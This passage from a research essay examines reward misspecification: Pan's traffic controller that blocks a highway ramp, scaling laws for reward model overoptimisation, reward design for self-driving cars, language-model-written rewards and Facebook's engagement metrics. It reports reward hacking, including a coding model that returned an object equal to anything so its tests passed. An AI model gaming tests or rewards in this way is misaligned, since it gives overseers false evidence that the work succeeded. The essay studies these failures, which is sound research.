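| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. They also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In Riverraid, a proxy that underweighted smooth movement did no harm as the network grew, but longer training with it raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. So the table probably understates how many of the proxies can fail.

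In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively beyond a certain network size, and the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy reward rose. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and point out that anyone extrapolating from smaller networks would have had little warning.

### How a traffic controller learns to block a ramp

The clearest case involves a car waiting to join a highway. The designers want short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little, while larger networks learned to stay stopped on the ramp.

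A made-up example shows how stopping a car on the ramp can improve the proxy. Suppose nine cars are on a three-kilometre highway and a tenth is about to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds each. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. The average speed across all ten is then 27 metres per second, so the proxy has improved. But once the tenth car's journey has lasted more than 300 seconds, the average commute is longer than if it had merged, and it keeps getting longer while the car waits.

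Average speed is a reasonable measure. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reran this task and found that higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when cars follow a standard model of human driving. The relationship no longer holds when a car does something human drivers hardly ever do, such as parking on a ramp indefinitely.

Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad controllers automatically, by comparing their actions with those of a smaller controller that people had approved. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random bad controller as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. When speed replaced commuting time in the reward, the three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 percent. A person watching the ramp would presumably do much better, as with the boat in CoastRunners.

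### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation in finer detail, using language models. The models answered a broad range of instructions, so the task was not narrow, but the experiment is still relevant because they held the proxy fixed and optimised against it increasingly hard.

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The small model's score was the proxy and the gold model's score was the true objective. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup cannot detect any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

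They optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities separate. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

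best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The score starts at zero, α sets how fast it rises, and β sets how much the proxy's errors lower it. Under best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

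A larger reward model has a smaller β, so the peak is higher and comes later. In the reinforcement learning formula, increasing the ratio of α to β from three to four moves the peak from a distance of about 7.4 to about 20. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also gave it a good score. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a confused sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a negative gold score. But among 30,000, the top answer was a sentence about potholes damaging cars, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Most people would not, so the gold model is also flawed.

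Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy faster than a smaller one, contrary to their expectations. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. They tested only these two sizes, and warned that the pattern might not hold once models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

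### What the successors changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

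Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds no reliable gain. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 about doubles log M, and so doubles the safe amount of optimisation, but raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The exact form is uncertain, since a plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, but growth is slow either way.

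In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied a narrower task, creative writing. They had language models judge which of two stories was better, and used those verdicts to train other models to write. A gold-standard judge trained on Reddit votes then rated the trained models' stories. Training with a larger judge generally led to higher ratings, even when the judge was already larger than the model it trained.

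In this experiment, the writer's size mattered only with some judges. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the two smallest writers were still near their best at the end of about 460 training steps, while the 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion one at around step 130. When the judges gave only a verdict, the 8-billion writer kept improving until step 450 and reached the highest rating of all. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, so a developer who chose a judge by its accuracy could choose the worse one to train against.

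These ratings warrant the same caution as Gao's. When a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge trained a writer of the same size, 94 percent of the stories began with the same line at the point when the writer's ratings were highest. A second AI judge compared the best writers from the two kinds of training and preferred the verdict-only side in just 42 of 80 cases.

### Do larger models exploit a fixed reward more?

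In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. In their account, a reward reduces complicated human aims to a simple score, so good and bad behaviour can score the same, and a stronger search finds whichever is easier.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, for example, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded a coding model with 14 billion parameters for passing an incomplete set of tests, and checked its programs against a complete set. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. One trick was to return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. A model needs a fair amount of programming knowledge to find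 this trick, and Beigi and colleagues observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them.

But *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. The tested models received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A crude reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. A larger AI model, used as the standard of correctness, classed 42.6 percent of the smallest tested model's outputs as reward hacking, but only 18.3 percent of the largest tested model's.

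| Parameters | Hacking rate, crude reward | Hacking rate, reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The better reward improved the 4-billion-parameter model more than an eightfold increase in size did. Increasing the size also did not make the crude reward safe. Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9 percent of the answers from the model trained with the crude reward were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

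Other results are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models of three sizes, each trained on medical questions with a weak AI grading the answers. The larger models gave better answers overall, but the share of newly credited points that a stronger panel rejected grew at a similar rate in all three. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of finished coding agents, found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests was smaller for stronger models but never zero. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collected earlier results on reward hacking and model size, and listed some in which hacking increases with size, some in which it decreases and some in which it barely changes.

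A plausible explanation is that a more capable model is better both at the task and at finding flaws in the reward. Pan's traffic controllers learned from the proxy alone, so a larger network had no other source of information about what the designers wanted. Yao's models had already learned a lot about images and questions, and the larger ones could do the task properly more often. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, but they show that exploitation doesn't always grow with model size.

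### Keeping the system close to familiar behaviour

Developers usually limit how far they optimise a reward. Lambert calls the reward signal in training from human feedback "at best a proxy objective, requiring regularization", which usually means a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. In Gao's experiments, a penalty of this kind, the KL penalty, had an effect similar to stopping training early and did not raise the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from its starting point.

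Laidlaw and colleagues tested different penalties on three of Pan's tasks. The usual kind compares the agent's actions with those of an existing policy, such as a model of human driving. Their alternative also compares the situations the agent ends up in. The table shows the true reward, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Existing policy | No penalty | Penalty on unusual actions | Penalty on unusual situations and actions |
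|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in all three tasks. The usual penalty prevented this, but it improved on the existing policy only in traffic. The glucose task shows why, since giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action but over many doses takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

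This is encouraging for narrow systems, which often replace something that already works tolerably and can serve as the reference. But the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and designers cannot choose it that way if they cannot measure the true reward. A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues found that the weakest penalty they tried gave the highest-rated stories.

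### Are these proxies chosen to fail?

Pan's results may suggest that narrow systems are safe only while they are weak. One objection is that the researchers built in the flaws they found.

The sceptic has a point about two of the five failures. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues treated the cost to a poorer patient as the true objective and the patient's health as the flawed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. The larger network gave more insulin to reduce health risks, which is a failure only if cost is the true objective. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It failed because early restrictions were politically damaging. Nobody wants a car to stay on a ramp indefinitely, so the three traffic failures are harder to dismiss.

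Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, and made proxies by blending each true reward with another random reward. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The effect was milder for agents that gave most weight to immediate rewards, which fits the idea that a short horizon offers some protection. Engineers don't choose proxies at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often real projects fail, but it does show that overoptimisation can occur without anyone designing a proxy to produce it.

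The claim that narrow systems are safe only while weak is therefore too strong. Four of Pan's nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew, and Yao's larger models hacked less. But a test result applies to a system at the capability it had when engineers tested it. Engineers would have been right to approve the small traffic controller, but a larger network with the same job and reward would have blocked the ramp. Reviewer 4's method of testing until a system is safe enough can handle this if engineers repeat the tests after every upgrade, including upgrades that don't change the objective.

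## How do engineers write and test objectives for narrow systems?

Reviewer 4 held that getting an objective right is simply part of engineering a narrow system. Engineers do revise their objectives constantly, which removes many of the failures they can see. But researchers who have examined the resulting objectives have often found serious faults, even in objectives that experts wrote for simple tasks.

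### The revision loop

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes how an engineer designs a reward function for a self-driving car. The engineer picks some representative traffic scenarios and writes a reward function that produces good driving in all of them. The engineer then test-drives the car, in simulation and on real roads, until it does something undesirable in a situation the scenarios didn't cover, then revises the reward and starts again. With luck, the reward is good enough by the time people use the car. For many systems the process never ends, because they keep meeting situations that nobody foresaw, such as new road layouts and traffic conditions in the case of the car. This cycle of training a system, observing it, correcting its objective and training it again is the revision loop. Researchers sometimes jokingly call it "graduate student descent", after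 gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks.

Rewarding a car only for arriving safely has the same problem as rewarding only wins in NetHack, because an untrained car almost never arrives. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour they expect to lead to success, such as staying near the centre of the lane. This speeds up learning, but the added rewards can conflict with the real aim. For example, a car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason not to move away from an erratic driver.

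One kind of shaping provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The designer gives every situation a value, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the agent's reward each time it moves. An agent that circles back to its starting point then gains nothing from the shaping, apart from an adjustment for delay, so the boat in CoastRunners could not have gained reward from this kind of shaping by circling in its lagoon. Designers seldom use this method, at least in published work on driving.

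### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving systems. They examined ten closely, in most cases writing to the papers' authors for missing details. They also devised eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

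| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving, with no assurance that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; of these, none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | Scoring a clearly worse drive above a better one | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | All 9 reward functions |
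| Learnable loopholes | Encouraging a bad habit that trained cars pick up | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Leaving out something that matters, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Counting the same outcome twice | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until training works | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Not stating the reward, discounting, time step or stopping rules in full | 9 of 10 papers |

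Knox and colleagues tested whether an objective ranks outcomes as people would by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The objective in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave the car 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It subtracted 2 points for swerving fully out of the lane and 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre trip at 60 kilometres per hour, a crash at the halfway point therefore scores 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501, while staying parked scores 0 and arriving safely scores 1,003. The penalty for a wreck would have to exceed 501 points for the parked car to outscore the one that crashes.

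A car trained on this reward would not crash on purpose, since arriving scores twice as much. The fault matters when the car is unlikely to arrive. If heavy fog made a crash at the halfway point certain, setting off would still score higher than staying parked. One of the seven failing rewards came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

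Two reward functions scored staying parked above crashing, so Knox and colleagues asked how often the car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. The stricter function belonged to a system called LeTS-Drive. A typical successful trip of 40 metres scores about −31, because the car loses points for time and for changes of speed. Staying parked until the two-minute time limit scores −120, and crashing halfway through the trip scores about −2,342. A successful trip therefore scores about 89 points more than staying parked, and a crash scores about 2,222 points less, so 25 successful trips make up for one crash. At that rate, the car crashes once every 1.02 kilometres. (The review prints a smaller crash penalty because it omits the part that depends on speed, but its final distance is correct.) Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash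 about 2,000 times less often than that.

The exact distance depends on assumptions, such as how long a parked car keeps losing points, but changing these would hardly close a gap of that size. A better defence is that a large crash penalty can teach a poor driver never to move, and so stop it learning. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. This problem justifies a lenient reward early in training, but the final reward should not depend on how badly the car drove at first.

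The review also contains evidence in the engineers' favour. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes, and they suggest that trial and error had already removed them, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would change the reward. The flaw in the racing game was milder. Its reward kept the cars near the middle of the track, so they did not take the fastest line. The reviewers also suspect that designers usually train the final system for longer than the versions they used to tune the reward. If so, the final system optimises the reward more than any version on which it was tested.

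Better rewards are hard to write even for someone who knows all this. If a designer rewards a taxi for the share of the route it completes, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi. Combining progress with safety and comfort is harder still because they have different units. One suggestion in the review is to convert them all to monetary values. Governments already do this for some risks. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million.

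### How experts do on an easy task

Rewards for driving might be unusually bad because driving is difficult. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested designers on a much simpler task. They first surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92 percent of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 people with relevant training, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another.

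Each episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The participants knew that the true objective was the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. They had to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have rewarded only not being hungry, because all the available algorithms could learn from that, but 97 percent of them added shaping.

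Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each of the 30 submitted rewards. It matched the intended behaviour for 25 rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. Participants were supposed to write a reward that worked for every layout, so 16 of the rewards (53 percent) failed to encode the task.

The usual cause was that participants ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One participant gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of these problems, and 1 for having neither. With these rewards, an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.5 on nearly every step, close to 100 points in an episode, without ever eating. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39 percent chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty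 again, so staying at the water is the better policy. If the food is three steps away, the chance is 73 percent and the trip is worthwhile. The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go". Only 30 percent of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Participants also tended to overfit their rewards to one learning algorithm or its settings, so that the rewards worked badly with others. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them rejected a reward that scored 138,092 over training with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

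To see how common this sensitivity is, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with different settings, including the discount factor, which determines how much a reward counts if it comes a step later. They ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did at the task, then measured the correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between rankings from different discount factors was only 0.04 to 0.12.

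This kind of overfitting needn't worry a team that never changes its algorithm, but it is another reason to repeat the tests after an upgrade. The failures to encode the task are more worrying, because the participants knew the true objective exactly and could have used it as the reward. Still, they spent an hour on one artificial task, and engineers with months to work would presumably notice if their agent never ate.

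### Tools for checking a reward

Designers can catch some of these faults before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares outcomes in pairs. P is the number of pairs that the reward function ranks the same way as the person, and Q is the number it ranks the opposite way. If there are no ties, the score is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from −1 when every pair is reversed to 1 when every pair matches.

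In their driving example, arriving safely is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives safely 90 percent of the time and otherwise crashes is therefore worth 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than accept one crash in ten trips, but agrees with the rest of the ranking. The four outcomes make six pairs, and the person agrees with the reward function on five and disagrees on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The designer can see that something is wrong before testing the car on a road or in simulation.

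Eleven practitioners tried the tool while choosing between finished reward functions for the hunger and thirst task. It raised their success rate at picking rewards that trained good agents by 41 percent. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners adjusted eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw an expert's preferences within 15 pairs of video clips and the total reward their own weights gave each clip. Six also saw the alignment score. Landers trained on those six participants' final rewards touched down on the pad in 63 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent for the other five participants.

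These groups are very small. The standard error for the group without the score was also 20 percentage points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would produce. The score also saved little work, as participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others. But the poor results without the score are still informative, because these practitioners had advanced degrees and could check their weights against every clip.

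The alignment score covers only the outcomes included in the comparison. A program by He and Dragan is designed to find missing outcomes. It treats each reward the designer writes as evidence about the true objective and keeps a range of guesses that fit this evidence. It then proposes the traffic situation where the designer's next reward would narrow that range the most. In a simplified task of merging into another lane, the program found harder test cases and improved the car's behaviour in new situations more quickly. The program needs a simulator that can already produce the kinds of situation the car will meet.

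### When language models write the rewards

Engineers can now automate much of the revision loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes reward functions as short programs. In one run of a system called Eureka, the language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm learning to press a button, and Eureka trained a controller on each. The best controller pressed the button in 89 percent of attempts, and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward, gave the language model data on how the values of that reward's components had changed during training, and prompted it to write a better version.

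Automated rewards typically train much more capable controllers than human-written ones, but later rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted weights. The researchers also measured how far each reward was from the human-written reference reward for the task. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, five rounds of revision moved the reward significantly closer to the reference in one case and significantly further away in ten. A different reward can train an equally good controller, so the new rewards aren't necessarily wrong, but better performance was not evidence that the language model had recovered the designers' objective.

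Two of the paper's authors then watched videos of the trained robots without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether each robot had done the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies exceeded 75 percent of the reference reward, but the robots flailed wildly and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural.

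The ratings are weak evidence because there were only two raters and both helped to write the paper, though most people would agree that the flailing isn't walking. A bigger problem is that 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks were the lowest possible, so the low-scoring robots looked unnatural too. Two controllers that the researchers wrote by hand provide better evidence. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the nine learned policies. The reference reward for walking combines an upright posture, forward speed and low effort, none of which requires a normal gait. People wrote that reward, so the flaw isn't unique to language models.

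In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Someone watching the video might not have noticed. For tasks in which a robot helps a patient, the raters' judgements of success correlated only weakly with the benchmark's own measure (0.36, compared with 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks), partly because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. However, the policy scored poorly on a separate reward designed to reflect human preferences.

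Replacing the human viewer with an AI judge does not solve this. The judge was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies, but on high-scoring ones its average error was 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the raters' error stayed near 0.23. At one stage the judge was scoring videos in which the camera angle hid the result, and the researchers noticed only when a person looked at them. However, most of the robots that succeeded behaved acceptably. Across the tasks with naturalness ratings, the raters gave 75 videos high marks for completing the task, and only 11 of those had very low marks for naturalness.

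### What products add

An engineer could fairly object that nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators and research papers. The scratching robot was not a commercial product, and the researchers found its fault before it touched a patient. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research relies on benchmarks with ready-made rewards, whereas in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds. Commercial teams therefore have a stronger reason to get the reward right than researchers who need a result for a paper.

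Engineers also don't have to rely on the reward alone. Companies testing self-driving cars in California put a safety driver in the car. They must report each collision and how far the cars travel between disengagements, when the driver takes over or the system switches off. Knox and colleagues point out that distance per disengagement ignores how difficult the roads were and what the driver prevented. A car that crashed every kilometre would still fail such a test.

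Developers can also replace some penalties with constraints, as Roy proposes. Enough reward of another kind can outweigh a penalty, as 500 metres of progress outweighed a wreck in CARLA, but no amount of progress can make up for violating a constraint. For robots, some automated methods add stages before deployment. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, prompts the language model for rewards that produce smooth and stable motion. It then tests how far conditions such as friction can vary before the controller fails, trains new controllers across that range, and compares them on a real robot.

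Some narrow systems have worked outside the laboratory. Dharna and colleagues mention that developers have used reinforcement learning to optimise data centres, control plasma in fusion reactors and speed up the design of computer chips. The data centre is probably the best industrial example for Reviewer 4 because, as with the lift controller, engineers can measure nearly everything that matters, including electricity use and temperature. Success there shows that reinforcement learning can work well in such a system, but we can't tell from it how many revisions the objective needed.

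Caring for a patient is harder, since a robot's reward can hardly capture everything that matters to the person it touches. Ordinary engineering can still solve part of the problem. An international standard already limits the contact force of robots that work beside people, and an arm built to meet it could not press with 3 kilonewtons, whatever its reward function.

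## What do deployed ranking and scoring systems show about narrow tasks with wide reach?

Facebook's News Feed has one task, deciding which posts each user sees first, and nearly three billion people were using Facebook by 2021. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 online argument in which two computer scientists drew opposite conclusions from the feed's history. Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, argued that people need a way to change a machine's objective quickly when problems appear, and gave Facebook as an example. The company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Stuart Russell replied that this "makes my point for me", saying Facebook had dropped those objectives only because they were wrong. He granted that the platform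 was not very intelligent but thought it very powerful, because it connected with billions of people for hours every day.

LeCun called the story unremarkable, arguing that laws and contracts are proxies too and that people correct them when bad side effects emerge. Russell agreed it was fortunate Facebook could reset the objective, but assumed that the feed was now optimising another fixed objective, within a company whose own fixed objective was profit.

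Neither of them looked closely at the metric that had replaced time spent. By then, Facebook's own researchers had been finding problems with it for more than a year.

### From time spent to "meaningful social interactions"

In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over public content. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so it had anticipated at least one way of gaming the new measure. Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018) reported that the company would judge its success by engagement, such as comments, instead of time spent.

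*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes two motives. In public, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected time spent on the platform to fall. Internal memos also show a business motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

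Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or message was worth 30. A comment's points did not depend on whether it was friendly. The company then multiplied the points by factors that depended on how the people were connected. Before this multiplication, a holiday photo with 200 likes and 5 significant comments would score 350 points, while a post that started a quarrel, with 20 likes and 40 significant comments, would score 1,220.

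In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. Facebook's data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They blamed the heavy weight given to reshared posts, which were unusually likely to contain misinformation and violent content.

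Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's imaginary recommender only divides users' attention among existing items. On a real platform, publishers also write new posts to suit the ranking. In 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed was losing traffic, so it had an interest in complaining, but political parties described something similar. One Polish party's social media team estimated that Facebook's ranking change had led the party to raise its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent, though a party has some reason to blame an algorithm for its tone.

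### Correcting the weights

Facebook kept revising the measure. The Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how the value of two emoji reactions changed.

| Date | Value of "angry", in likes | Value of "love", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

A Facebook staff member had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. A proposal to reduce the value of several reactions began to circulate that July, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. When Facebook finally set the value of "angry" to zero, its data scientists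 found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, objected that most coverage had played down the "love" reaction, which had the same extra weight. People clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. This fairly corrects any suggestion that Facebook had singled out anger. However, a post's rank depends on how it compares with competing posts, not on weekly totals. Each angry reaction counted as five likes, so 1,000 of them outweighed 4,000 likes. The improvement after Facebook removed the weight also suggests that angry reactions mattered despite being rare.

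Some of the faults in Facebook's ranking were simpler. Until 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed. In 2019, a data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion. Facebook could demote a harmful post by halving its score, which worked for most posts but left a score of a billion at 500 million, still enough to reach the top of the feed. An engineer who tested the demotion on ordinary posts would have concluded that it worked.

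Facebook was more reluctant to make a larger correction. One part of the measure, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Hagey and Horwitz report that early tests showed that reducing this factor for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and that Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Its integrity team, which works on the quality of content, then proposed going further. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

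The documents behind the Post's report came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had shared them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Nieman Lab, 2021). The documents are unusually direct evidence of what the company knew, but outsiders can't check the experiments they describe. Facebook's spokesman replied to the Journal that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

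### What does engagement ranking do to readers?

In an independent comparison of feeds, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings of the recent tweets varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

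| What participants rated | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
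| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for users' stated preferences across all topics combined, but a poor one for politics. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had increased the time people spent on the platform, so a company that looked only at usage would have considered it a success.

The study compared two feeds for the same people rather than assigning people to different feeds for weeks. It gives good evidence of what the ranking selected and how readers felt immediately afterwards. But the ranking also influences whom people follow and what authors write, so it affected the recent tweets too. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

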